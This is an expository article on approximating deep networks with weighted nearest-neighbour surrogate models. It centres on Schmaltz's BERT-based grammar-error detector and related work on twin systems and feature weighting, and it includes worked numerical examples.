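# Approximating Deep Networks with Weighted Nearest-Neighbour Models

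## Nearest neighbours, learned representations and surrogate models

A nearest-neighbour approximation of a deep network is a much simpler model that reproduces the network's predictions from labelled examples. For each new input, it finds a few stored examples that the network represents similarly and adds up their labels, giving more weight to the closer ones. People can read these examples, so a teacher or an auditor could check, for example, the eight labelled sentences behind a prediction. The network itself is harder to interpret because each decision depends on millions of numerical parameters, few of which mean anything in isolation.

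*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2021) gives an example from English grammar. The network flags "informations" as an error in a learner's sentence, "There are some informations you have asked me about." A search through the words of about 28,700 training sentences, also written by learners, finds that the closest match is another "informations", in a sentence containing "tell you all the informations you need to know from me". The reader sees that sentence with the human annotators' error marks, the network's predictions for it, and the distance between the two words, 34.0.

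The network missed a second error in the learner's sentence, where "are" should be "is" once "information" is singular. The closest training word was the "are" in "there are three things which I would like to tell you", where "are" is correct. A reader can therefore guess why the network missed the error, but it is harder to tell whether that guess is right.

### The K-nearest-neighbour rule

Predicting from neighbours is much older than deep networks. In *Discriminatory Analysis. Nonparametric Discrimination*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges (1951) studied how to decide which of two populations an observation z came from. If the statistician knows how probable z is under each population, f(z) and g(z), the best rule compares the ratio f(z)/g(z) with a threshold c. Fix and Hodges wanted a rule for when the statistician has a sample from each population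 but knows almost nothing else, not even the general shape of f and g.

Fix and Hodges first considered counting how many sample points of each kind fall inside a small region around z. A very small region catches too few points for the counts to be reliable, and a large one averages over places that are unlike z. They therefore suggested choosing a number k and taking the region around z that holds exactly k points from the two samples combined. If M of the m points in the first sample and N of the n points in the second lie in that region, the rule compares M/m with c·N/n. When the samples are equally large and c is 1, this is a majority vote among the k nearest points. They proved that the rule comes to agree with the ideal ratio rule as the samples grow, provided that k also grows, but more slowly than the samples.

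A K-nearest-neighbour (K-NN) model is any predictor that combines the labels, or other recorded values, of the K stored examples closest to the input.

With K = 1, the model copies the label of the closest example. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed that with unlimited data this rule's error rate is at most twice the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule could reach on the problem. If there are two classes and the less common label occurs with probability p at a given input, the best possible rule predicts the more common label and errs with probability p. With enough data, the nearest stored example is almost identical to the new input, so their labels are effectively two independent draws from the same distribution. The copying rule errs when these labels differ, which happens with probability 2p(1−p), and that is never more than 2p. Cover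 (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample.

These results are about very large samples, and Fix and Hodges left moderate samples to further experiments. The proofs also depend on the nearest example being close to the input, which is hard to achieve when the inputs are photographs or sentences.

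### Weighting neighbours by distance

A plain vote gives the eighth neighbour as much say as the first. The usual remedy goes back to two statisticians, Nadaraya and Watson, who in 1964 independently proposed a weighted average over the stored examples. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, build on it and write it in this form:

prediction(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₘyₘ

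Here yᵢ is the label of stored example i, and wᵢ is its weight. A kernel, which is a function that decreases with distance, gives each stored example a value, and dividing each value by the total makes the weights sum to one. The ordinary K-NN vote is the special case in which the K nearest examples each have weight 1/K and all others have weight zero.

To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 and the kernel is exp(−distance).

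| Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight | Label | Weight × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | +1 | +0.665 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | −1 | −0.245 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |

A simple vote gives −1, by two to one, but the weighted sum is +0.33, so the weighted prediction is +1. The table accounts for that prediction completely. It shows which example decided the prediction and by how much, and a reader can work out what would happen if that example's label were wrong. To get a probability instead of a signed score, one adds up the weights of the examples with each label, which gives +1 a probability of 0.665.

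Schmaltz keeps this form and uses eight neighbours. However, each neighbour contributes both its label and the network's prediction for it, and three fitted parameters set the balance.

### Representations and the support set

Nearest-neighbour methods need a sensible measure of distance, which raw inputs rarely provide. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the subject the same. Words can also have the opposite problem. The word "at" is an error in "an answer at this question" and correct in "at home", yet comparing spellings puts the two uses at distance zero. Card and colleagues also point out that data become sparse as the number of dimensions grows, and that the notion of proximity itself becomes problematic. Like Schmaltz, they use a neural network to produce the numbers to compare.

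Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Schmaltz's grammar network starts from BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters that was trained largely by filling in missing words in a very large body of text. A small additional layer condenses BERT's output into 1,000 numbers for each word. The distance between two words is the Euclidean distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers.

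Distance in this space tends to be more useful because a classifier's final step is usually little more than a weighted sum and a threshold. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to arrange inputs so that this simple step can tell the classes apart. Words that call for the same decision in similar contexts tend to end up close together, even when they are different words. A second version of the grammar network, with additional training on word-level error labels, flagged "Palace" in "booked in Palace Hotel". The nearest training word was "Central", from "in Central Exhibition Hall". The two words share almost nothing except their position. Each begins the name of a building and follows "in" with no article.

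Schmaltz reports that matched words and their contexts are often similar, particularly when the distance is low. The distances are meaningful only within the network that produced them. For example, the two occurrences of "informations" are 34.0 apart in the first grammar network and 24.0 apart in the second, although the sentences are the same.

The support set is the database that the search runs through. For each word, Schmaltz's version stores the representation, the sentence the word came from, the network's prediction for the word, and the true label of the sentence, plus the true label of the word itself where annotators have supplied one. The stored representation of a single word is called an exemplar vector. Each exemplar vector belongs to one example, so there is a sentence to show the reader, whereas some other methods compare an input with the average of each class. The support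 set is usually the training set, but it can overlap with the training set only in part, or not at all.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complicated one, including its mistakes, so that people can study the simple model instead. Here, the complicated model is the original network, and the surrogate is a weighted K-NN over the network's representations.

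Card and colleagues divide work on interpretability into two kinds. Some researchers build models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of if-then rules. Others keep the complex model and construct explanations that approximate its inner workings. A surrogate is of the second kind, so its explanations are also approximate. An ordinary network computes probabilities from the input and its parameters, without consulting the training examples. Card and colleagues therefore call the common habit of inspecting an input's nearest neighbours "only an approximation" for such networks. They avoid this problem by building a classifier whose actual output is a weighted sum over the training examples, but they concede that it is still difficult to explain why the model weighted the examples as it did. A surrogate has the same limitation, because the neighbours account for the step from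 representation to prediction but do not explain the representation itself.

Schmaltz's claims became stronger as the work developed. In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, the preprint of the 2021 paper, Schmaltz (2019) used the nearest training word to inspect predictions and veto doubtful ones, but described the approach in a footnote as "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense". The 2021 paper adds the weighted K-NN and presents it as an interpretable replacement for the network. How far that claim holds depends on what one wants from the replacement.

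### Precision, recall and F0.5

Grammar errors are rare, so the percentage of words a program labels correctly is a misleading measure. About 15% of words in Schmaltz's test set are errors, so a program that never flags anything is right on about 85% of words but is useless. Better measures are precision, the share of flagged words that are errors, and recall, the share of errors that the program flags.

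Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 20 are errors. A program flags 10 words, and 8 of those are errors. Its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/20, or 40%. The F0.5 score combines the two and leans towards precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Here that gives 1.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.667, or 66.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. A program that flags 40 words and catches 16 of the errors has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, and its F0.5 is only 44.4. Researchers on grammatical errors use this score on the assumption that people mind a false alarm more than a missed error. The network that flagged "informations" missed another error in the same sentence, but that was, if anything, better than its average. On the test set it had a precision of 54.9 and a recall of 29.1, for an F0.5 of 46.6.

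### Fidelity, accuracy and influence

One might ask three questions about a surrogate and its list of neighbours, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate gives the same output as the original network. Accuracy is how often a model's output matches the true label. If the network flags a correct word, a surrogate with perfect fidelity flags it too, and both are wrong. In one of Schmaltz's comparisons, on 14,867 words that he had held back from fitting, the eight-neighbour surrogate agreed with the network on 96.5% of words. Much of that agreement is easy to achieve, since most words are unremarkable and neither model flags them. With the network's flags treated as the truth, the surrogate's F0.5 was 76.9. Against the human labels, the surrogate scored 52.9 and the network 49.6. The surrogate's slight advantage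 can only have come from words where the two models disagreed. The gap is only about three points on one data set, but it does show that a good score against the true labels is not a measure of fidelity.

Influence is how much a prediction would change if one removed a training example and retrained the network. An example close to the input does not necessarily have much influence. If twenty learners in the training set wrote "informations", deleting the nearest example would probably not change the network's verdict, because the network would still learn the same thing from the other nineteen. By contrast, deleting an example from the support set can immediately change the surrogate's output by a calculable amount, without changing the network's parameters.

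In one experiment, Schmaltz added 50,000 sentences of news text to the support set of a network that had never trained on them, so the search could return news sentences as nearest neighbours. Such a neighbour may closely resemble the input and carry useful information about the right answer, but it cannot have influenced the network's prediction. When a neighbour does come from the training set, its influence is unknown until somebody retrains the network without it or reliably estimates the effect of doing so.

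## Choosing the representation in which distance is measured

Each layer of a network computes a different representation of an input, as a list of numbers, so the input's nearest neighbour can change from layer to layer. Anyone building a nearest-neighbour surrogate must therefore choose which layer's representations to compare, and this choice determines which training examples a reader will see. They can also rescale the numbers before comparing them, so that those with more effect on the prediction count for more in the distance.

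### Early and late layers

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured how much the choice of layer matters before they tested the effect of removing the neighbours and retraining. For 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they found the nearest training image at several layers of a trained network and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. They used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes.

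| Layer, from input to output | Agreement on MNIST | Agreement on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer measured | 96.2% | 32.8% |
| Layers in between | 97.7%, 97.9%, 98.3%, 99.5%, 99.7% | 75.6%, 87.7% |
| Last layer | 99.8% | 88.1% |

MNIST is too easy to be very useful for comparing layers, since even the first layer gives 96.2% agreement with the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the first layer gives only 32.8%, and picking a training photograph at random would give about 10%. The gap between early and late layers on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be sampling error, but the final increase from 87.7% to 88.1% amounts to four photographs. Yadav and Chaudhuri conclude that the last layer is best, but their figures support choosing any of the last few layers about as well.

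Even at the last layer, the nearest photograph's label differed from the network's prediction in 119 of 1,000 cases. For example, the explanation for a prediction of "horse" might be a picture of a deer.

Neighbours found in late layers agree better with the network's prediction because the network computes it from those layers, but this also limits what a reader can learn from them. If only the final class probabilities were compared, two photographs that the network rates as 90% dog and 10% cat would be at distance zero, even if one shows a poodle on a sofa and the other a greyhound on a beach. Agreement would be high, but the reader would learn little more than that the network had given both the same answer. A good representation has to be close enough to the output to follow the prediction and still contain enough detail for a match to be informative. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method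 by Papernot and McDaniel, searches for neighbours at every layer instead of choosing one.

### Schmaltz's added layer

Schmaltz trained a new layer on top of BERT and took the representation from that layer. BERT itself stays frozen, so training on the grammar task doesn't change its 340 million parameters. For each word, the new layer receives 1,024 numbers from each of BERT's top four layers and a 300-number word embedding, for a total of 4,396 numbers. The embedding depends only on the word, but BERT's numbers also depend on its context, so the new layer receives different inputs for a correct "at" and a mistaken one.

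The new layer then applies 1,000 filters to each word. Each filter has 4,396 weights and a constant. It multiplies each of the word's numbers by the corresponding weight, then adds the products and the constant to get one filter value. These are convolution filters of width one, so each covers a single word at a time, and any information about the rest of the sentence has to come through BERT.

At this point, a 15-word sentence has 15,000 filter values, which the network has to reduce to a single decision. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value for each filter, which leaves 1,000 numbers however long the sentence is. A linear layer multiplies these by one set of weights to get a score for "contains an error", and by another set to get a score for "contains no error". Softmax then turns the two scores into probabilities.

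Of the 6.6 million parameters that Schmaltz added, about 4.4 million are in the filters, 2.25 million are in the word embeddings, and 2,002 are in the linear layer.

### From a sentence score to word scores

The network so far only judges whole sentences, but a learner needs to know which word is wrong. Max-pooling makes it possible to find out, because each of the 1,000 surviving values came from one particular word. As Schmaltz explains in the preprint, one can trace every term in the sentence score back to its filter and then to its word. The positive and negative contributions of word n are:

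s⁺(n) = b⁺ + Σₘ W⁺ₘ · gₘ · [n = nₘ]

s⁻(n) = b⁻ + Σₘ W⁻ₘ · gₘ · [n = nₘ]

Here gₘ is the value kept for filter m, and nₘ is the word it came from. The square bracket equals 1 if n = nₘ and 0 otherwise. W⁺ₘ and W⁻ₘ are the linear layer's weights for "error" and "no error", and b⁺ and b⁻ are its constants. The word's score is s⁺(n) − s⁻(n), and the network flags the word when this is above zero.

A made-up example with three words and four filters shows the arithmetic. The weight column gives W⁺ₘ − W⁻ₘ, and b⁺ − b⁻ is −0.4.

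| Filter | "some" | "informations" | "arrived" | Surviving value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0, from "informations" | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0, from "some" | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2, from "arrived" | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |

The sentence score is 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = +1.2, so the network classifies the sentence as containing an error. The word scores are −1.2 for "some", +2.6 for "informations" and −1.0 for "arrived", so it flags only "informations". The word scores add up to the sentence score except for the constant, −0.4, which every word receives in full. A word that supplies none of the surviving values therefore scores −0.4, and the network does not flag it.

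This works best when each filter covers one word. A filter that spans four words gives credit to all four, even if only one relates to the error. A network can therefore classify sentences well but be a poor guide to which words matter. Schmaltz also trained a network over BERT with 300 filters that were three to five words wide. It classified whole sentences about as well as the main network, but only 27% of the words it flagged were errors, against 48% for the main network. It caught more of the errors, 62% against 37%. The two networks also differ in their number of filters, so width may not be the only reason for these differences.

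### The exemplar vector

A word's exemplar vector is the list of its 1,000 filter values, before ReLU and max-pooling:

r(n) = (h₁(n), h₂(n), …, h₁₀₀₀(n))

In the example, the exemplar vector of "informations" is (2.0, 0.4, 0.6, −1.0). When BERT splits a rare word into fragments, Schmaltz averages the fragments' vectors so that each word still has one vector.

Only the first of these four numbers affected the word's score. Max-pooling discarded 0.4 and 0.6 because other words had larger values, and ReLU removed the −1.0, but all four numbers count equally in the distance to another word. The extra numbers carry information about the word and its context, so they may help find matches that a reader recognises as similar. However, they can also place two words far apart because of differences that had no effect on either score.

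Conversely, words with identical exemplar vectors can receive different scores. Suppose that "informations" appears with the same four values in another sentence, where some other word has a value of 2.5 on filter 1. Max-pooling now selects that other word for the filter, and the score of "informations" falls from +2.6 to −0.4, so the network no longer flags it. Schmaltz's notation treats the score as a function of the exemplar vector alone, which is slightly too simple, because max-pooling also depends on the other words in the sentence. Exact matches are unlikely because BERT's output varies with context, but near-matches are possible. A surrogate whose only input is r(n) cannot distinguish such cases, however many neighbours it uses.

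The surrogate approximates the added layer's word score from the filter values, so one still has to run all of BERT and all 1,000 filters on each new sentence. The neighbours replace ReLU, max-pooling and the linear layer, which together have 2,002 of the roughly 347 million parameters. Schmaltz's description of the result as "a simple weighting over exemplars and associated labels" therefore fits only the output step.

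### Three versions of the grammar network

The filters, and therefore the distances, depend on the added layer's training. The learners' sentences in Schmaltz's training set come from the public part of the First Certificate in English (FCE) data set, which has another 2,200 sentences for development and 2,700 for testing. Two of the three main versions of the network never use the annotators' word-by-word marks in training.

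The basic version learns only from whether each sentence contains an error. The next version starts from the basic one and adds a constraint on the word scores. Training pushes the lowest word score in every sentence below zero, because even a sentence with an error has some correct words. It also pushes the highest word score above zero if the sentence contains an error, and below zero if it does not. This is the network that flagged "informations". The last version also starts from the basic one but trains on the annotators' marks for individual words.

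| Version | Labels used in training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Sentences | 47.7 | 36.7 | 45.0 |
| With constraint | Sentences | 54.9 | 29.1 | 46.6 |
| With word labels | Sentences, then words | 75.0 | 31.4 | 58.7 |

The constraint reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. Word labels raise precision much further. The version with word labels scored 58.7, slightly ahead of the best earlier system in Schmaltz's comparison, which scored 57.3 with a more complicated final stage over BERT. This suggests that one can get a vector for each word without accepting a worse classifier.

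### Weighting features by their effect on the prediction

Schmaltz's distance weights all 1,000 filters equally, although the linear layer may give some of them almost no weight. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, instead use the network's feature weights, which express how much each feature matters to its output, in the K-NN search. They define a twin system as a neural network paired with a case-based reasoning system, which solves new problems by looking up similar old ones. The case-based system is typically K-NN and works from the same data as the network. They found that researchers had been building such pairs for more than 25 years under various names, but that hardly any had seriously examined which weights to use.

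Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, tested several answers. Their own method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), starts from the fact that a linear model's output is a sum of products:

score = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + constant

Each product cᵢ = xᵢwᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and COLE measures distances between lists of contributions instead of lists of features. Suppose an input has features (2, 5) and the predicted class has weights (3, 0). Training example A has features (2, 0), training example B has features (1, 5), and the network assigns both to the same class as the input. B is closer to the input in raw features, at distance 1, while A is at distance 5. After multiplying by the weights, the input and A both become (6, 0) and B becomes (3, 0), so A is at distance 0 and B is at distance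 3. The second feature no longer affects the distance because its weight is zero, which means it has no effect on the class score.

Multiplying each feature by its weight gives its contribution when only one linear layer lies between the features and the output. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) uses this method in COLE-HP, where HP stands for Hadamard product, the multiplication of two lists number by number. With several layers in between, there is no single weight for each feature, so its contribution has to be estimated. DeepLIFT does this by comparing each feature with a reference value and working backwards through the layers to estimate how much the difference changed the output. With a single linear layer and a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives the same product. Another option is the gradient, the rate at which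 the class score changes with each feature. The software documented in deel-ai's *COLE* uses the gradient by default.

Kenny and Keane measured agreement as the share of test cases where the K-NN and the network predict the same class. The image results below use the single nearest neighbour and compare raw features with DeepLIFT contributions at the same layer. MNIST-Fashion contains pictures of clothing.

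| Data set and network | Features | Raw features | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 128 | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 81.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 78.3% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, with a frozen general-purpose network | 1,000 | 70.5% | 98.4% |

The last row is the closest to Schmaltz's arrangement. Kenny and Keane took the features from a 572-layer network trained on a different set of images, and trained only a small classifier on top. Raw features did worst in this row, and Kenny and Keane suggest that adapting the large network to CIFAR-10 would have brought both figures closer to 100%. Schmaltz also leaves the large network unchanged, but compares words by filter values trained on the grammar task. The results in the table are a reason to prefer those values to BERT's own output.

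The agreement of 99.7% or more on photographs is partly due to the design of the test. Before searching, Kenny and Keane removed every training case that the network itself misclassified, so that they could compare weighting methods cleanly. They report that leaving these cases in lowered agreement but did not appreciably change the ranking of the methods. But the misclassified cases are among those that someone using a surrogate in practice would most want to see.

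The contributions also depend on the network's prediction. In a network with ten classes, COLE multiplies each example's features by the weights for its predicted class. If the network narrowly classifies one photograph as a cat and a nearly identical one as a dog, their features are almost the same, but COLE multiplies them by different weights, so the products may be far apart. This makes it much easier to find a nearest neighbour with the same predicted class, but it may also remove from the list the photograph that would have shown the reader how close the decision was. One can search for that photograph separately, as Kenny and Keane did for a handwritten "4" whose nearest neighbour from another class was a "9".

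Kenny and Keane's results on tabular data, such as bank records, help show how much the weighting achieves by itself. In a yes-or-no task, the network has a single output, so the predicted class does not determine which weights apply. On four such data sets, average agreement rose from 94.7% with raw features to 98.3% with DeepLIFT contributions, removing about two thirds of the disagreements. On three data sets with more than two classes, it rose from 86.3% to 100%. Kenny and Keane think the extra weights in multi-class networks may explain the difference. Whether or not they are right, the weighting is useful, but the near-perfect scores on images probably overstate how much better the neighbours are.

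None of these scores shows which neighbours are best for a reader. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) kept the twin system and the network's predictions but changed the rule for choosing examples. COLE-HP returns the training images closest to the input, whereas their rule favours images that resemble the typical member of the predicted class, especially in the regions that matter most for that class. On handwritten Kannada digits, the images it chose were farther from the input than COLE-HP's (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the typical member of the class (4.14 against 5.55). Examples chosen this way may make a mistaken prediction easier to spot, but they reveal less about which stored cases the network represents like the input.

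### Storage and search

Comparing individual words takes more storage than comparing whole images, because every word needs its own vector. The 972 held-out sentences on which Schmaltz tested the surrogate contain 14,867 words, or about 15.3 per sentence, so the 28,700 training sentences contain about 439,000 words at the same rate. Each word needs 1,000 numbers, and a number normally takes four bytes, so the exemplar vectors fill about 1.8 GB. The text itself would fit into two or three megabytes. Storing the original 4,396 numbers per word would take 7.7 GB, so the filters also save space. By comparison, all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, with one vector of 1,000 numbers each, need only 240 MB.

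Retraining the filters also puts the vectors out of date. Every distance changes, and the whole support set has to go through the network again.

An exact search compares the new word with every stored word. With 439,000 vectors of 1,000 numbers each, that takes 439 million subtractions and as many multiplications for every word a learner writes. Graphics processors handle this repetitive arithmetic very well, and Schmaltz found exact search reasonably fast at this scale. For images, computing the contributions may take longer than finding the neighbours. On a laptop, Kenny and Keane needed almost two hours to compute the contributions for CIFAR-10. After that, computing the contributions of a new image took up to 30 seconds, and finding its neighbours took less than a twentieth of a second.

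Larger collections call for approximate search. A typical method sorts the vectors into groups in advance and searches only the groups nearest to the new input. This is much faster, but it sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour. Schmaltz avoided it in the experiments to keep out another source of variation. With approximate search, a disagreement between the surrogate and the network could come from a missed neighbour rather than a fault in the surrogate. If the program computes the final distances from the full vectors, the neighbour it finds is never closer than the true nearest one, so a miss can only make the input look more unusual than it is.

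The computation and storage required grow in proportion to the number of words. BERT's training text has 3.3 billion words, and storing 1,000 numbers for each would take about 13 terabytes. That is a small training set by present standards, and a trillion words would take 4,000 terabytes. Approximate search speeds up each query but still requires computing and storing the vectors, although compressing them can reduce the storage.

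In practice, a support set seldom needs to be that large, because the surrogate adds up labels, and nobody has marked the grammatical errors in billions of words. Schmaltz suggests including as much data as computationally feasible and declining to predict when the nearest match has no label. With only the FCE sentences in the support set, however, the search never returns anything from BERT's training text. The network may flag "informations" largely because the word is rare in that text, but the search will still show the reader a sentence by another learner.

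## The weighted sum and how it is fitted to the network

Once the search has found the nearest stored words, Schmaltz's surrogate makes a prediction from them using a weighted sum with three fitted parameters. It flags the new word as an error only if the sum is above zero. Schmaltz aims only to reproduce the sign of the network's word score, so the sum and the network's score can differ greatly in size without counting as a disagreement.

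### The 2021 formula

The surrogate's score for a new word is:

f_KNN = β + Σₖ wₖ · (tanh(sₖ) + γ · Yₖ)

The sum runs over the K nearest words in the support set. The terms are:

- sₖ is the original network's own word score for neighbour k, which is positive if the network flags that word.
- Yₖ is the true label of neighbour k, +1 for an error and −1 for no error.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, compresses any number into the range from −1 to +1.
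- wₖ is the weight of neighbour k. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
- γ is a fitted number that sets how much a label counts relative to a network score.
- β is a fitted constant that raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

The sum includes the network's own scores for the neighbours, so it is quite different from a vote of their labels. The abstract of Schmaltz's paper, however, mentions only a weighting over examples and their labels.

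The weights come from a softmax of the distances:

wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

Here dₖ is the distance between the exemplar vectors of the new word and neighbour k, and τ is the third fitted parameter. It controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If one neighbour is farther away than another by exactly τ, it gets about 37% of the other's weight. For three neighbours at distances 20, 22 and 30, the choice of τ makes a large difference:

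| τ | Weight at distance 20 | Weight at distance 22 | Weight at distance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.346 | 0.295 |

With a very small τ, the surrogate nearly copies the closest neighbour, and with a very large one it takes a plain average.

Only the differences between the distances affect the weights. Neighbours at 120, 122 and 130 get the same weights as neighbours at 20, 22 and 30, because the extra 100 cancels out of the fraction. A word unlike anything in the support set can therefore get a high score if its distant neighbours agree. This is why Schmaltz treats the raw distance to the nearest match as a separate piece of evidence about reliability.

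### What each neighbour contributes

The network's word scores vary much more than the labels do. Schmaltz reports scores for 92,597 test words from learners' sentences and news, using the network with the constraint on its word scores. Three quarters of the words it flagged scored above 2.80, and a quarter scored above 16.55. Three quarters of the words it did not flag scored below −9.25. Without tanh, a neighbour with a score of −16 and a weight of 0.075 would subtract 1.2 from the total instead of 0.075, and could easily outweigh two much closer neighbours.

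The compression also discards most of the differences between network scores. Since tanh(2.80) is already 0.993, a neighbour that scored 3 and one that scored 16 count almost equally. These figures are for test words, but if the stored words have similar scores, most of them contribute a value very close to +1 or −1 from the network. Adding the label leaves four common cases:

| Network's prediction for the neighbour | True label | Contribution before weighting | With γ = 0.5 |
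|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | 1 + γ | +1.5 |
| Error | No error | 1 − γ | +0.5 |
| No error | Error | −1 + γ | −0.5 |
| No error | No error | −1 − γ | −1.5 |

When γ is below 1, the network's prediction determines whether such a neighbour counts for or against an error, and the label only affects how strongly it counts. When γ is above 1, the label determines whether the neighbour counts for or against an error.

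The size of the surrogate's score therefore depends mainly on how much the neighbours agree, and much less on how large the network's scores for them were. For a positive γ, the surrogate's score is also limited to the range from β − 1 − γ to β + 1 + γ.

Another reason to include the network's predictions is that two of the three main grammar networks never train on word labels. For these networks, Yₖ is the label of the whole sentence that the neighbour came from. For example, the closest match for "informations" came from a training sentence that begins "I am very glad". That sentence contains an error, so every word in it gets the label +1, including "glad". The score of a baseline that marks every sentence as wrong implies that about 68% of the test sentences contain an error, but only about 15% of the words are errors. If the training sentences contain errors at similar rates, a majority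 vote of sentence labels would flag far too many words.

The stored scores separate the two words. If the network flags the stored "informations" but not "glad", "informations" contributes about 1 + γ and "glad" about −1 + γ. Schmaltz describes the label term in this setting as a kind of offset for the matched sentence. For the network trained on word labels, Yₖ is the neighbour's own label, so it is informative by itself, but the formula still includes both terms.

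### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that K is 3, τ is 5, γ is 0.5 and β is −0.2. The network flagged the two closest neighbours, and both have the label "error". It did not flag the third, whose label is "no error".

| Distance | Weight | Network score s | tanh(s) | Label Y | tanh(s) + 0.5Y | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.554 | 2 | 0.964 | +1 | 1.464 | +0.811 |
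| 22 | 0.371 | 0.5 | 0.462 | +1 | 0.962 | +0.357 |
| 30 | 0.075 | −1 | −0.762 | −1 | −1.262 | −0.095 |

The contributions add up to 1.07, and adding β gives 0.87, so the surrogate flags the new word. The network's scores for the neighbours contribute 0.648 to this total, the labels contribute 0.425, and β subtracts 0.2.

Now suppose an annotator finds that the first neighbour's label is wrong. Changing it from +1 to −1 reduces that neighbour's contribution from 0.811 to 0.257, and the total falls to 0.32. The surrogate still flags the word, even though the closest neighbour, which has more than half of the total weight, is now labelled "no error".

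In general, reversing the label of neighbour k moves the score by 2γwₖ, which is 0.55 here. The prediction changes only if that is enough to carry the score across zero. With the corrected label, the score as a function of γ is:

f_KNN = 0.448 − 0.258γ

This is negative only if γ is above about 1.74. At γ = 0.5, the score becomes negative only if the second neighbour's label is also reversed, and even then it is just −0.05. If the labels stayed as they were but the network's score for the first neighbour were −2 instead of 2, the total would drop to −0.19. In this example, the prediction depends more on the network's score for the closest neighbour than on that neighbour's label.

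The example makes the labels look somewhat more influential than they usually are, because network scores of 2 and 0.5 are low for flagged words. If all three neighbours had large positive network scores and error labels, correcting the first label would reverse the prediction only if γ were above about 7.4. If the first neighbour also had less than half of the total weight, no positive γ would be enough.

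To check whether the neighbours' labels produced a prediction, a reader needs the network's scores for those neighbours and the value of γ, as well as the labels. A reader who sees only a list of neighbours labelled "error" may assume that the labels did produce it. Schmaltz shows which words the network flagged in the matched sentences but does not report the fitted values of β, γ or τ, so readers cannot repeat the calculation above for his surrogates.

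The published scores give a minimum for |γ|. For the network trained on word labels, among the words where surrogate and network agreed, the surrogate's average score was 1.3 for flagged words and −1.6 for the rest, a gap of 2.9. The tanh terms can account for at most 2 of this gap and the labels for at most 2|γ|, so |γ| must be at least about 0.45. The labels therefore have a substantial effect in that surrogate. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only about 0.12 for the network with the constraint, and neither figure is an upper limit.

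### Fitting the three parameters

Schmaltz trains the original network first and leaves it unchanged while fitting the surrogate. During fitting, the support set is all or part of the training set. The words used for fitting have to come from elsewhere, because a word in the support set would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and the surrogate could copy the network's score for that word. He therefore splits the development set randomly in half, fits the surrogate on one half and checks the result on the other.

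The fitting uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Here the loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the surrogate's. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), first turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. If s is the network's score for the new word and f is the surrogate's, then:

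loss = −σ(s) · log σ(f) − (1 − σ(s)) · log(1 − σ(f))

The loss is lowest when f equals s, and it does not include the new word's true label. If the network wrongly flags a correct word, the loss is lower when the surrogate flags that word too. True labels enter only through the neighbours, as Yₖ. The fit therefore sets γ by how well the neighbours' labels help reproduce the network's output, not by how trustworthy those labels are.

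In the invented example, suppose the network's score for the new word is 3. The logistic function turns this into 0.953, and it turns the surrogate's score of 0.87 into 0.705. The loss is 0.39, and the lowest possible loss for this word is 0.19. Both models flag the word, so they agree, but the loss would still fall if the surrogate's score rose towards 3.

Real network scores constantly fall outside the range that the surrogate can reach with ordinary values of β and γ. It cannot reach a score of −12, for example, because the tanh terms can contribute no more than 1 in either direction. The loss therefore keeps pushing the surrogate's scores further from zero, and increasing γ is one way to do this if the labels usually agree with the network. So a large γ would be weak evidence that the labels carry information missing from the network's scores, because it might only have made the total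 larger.

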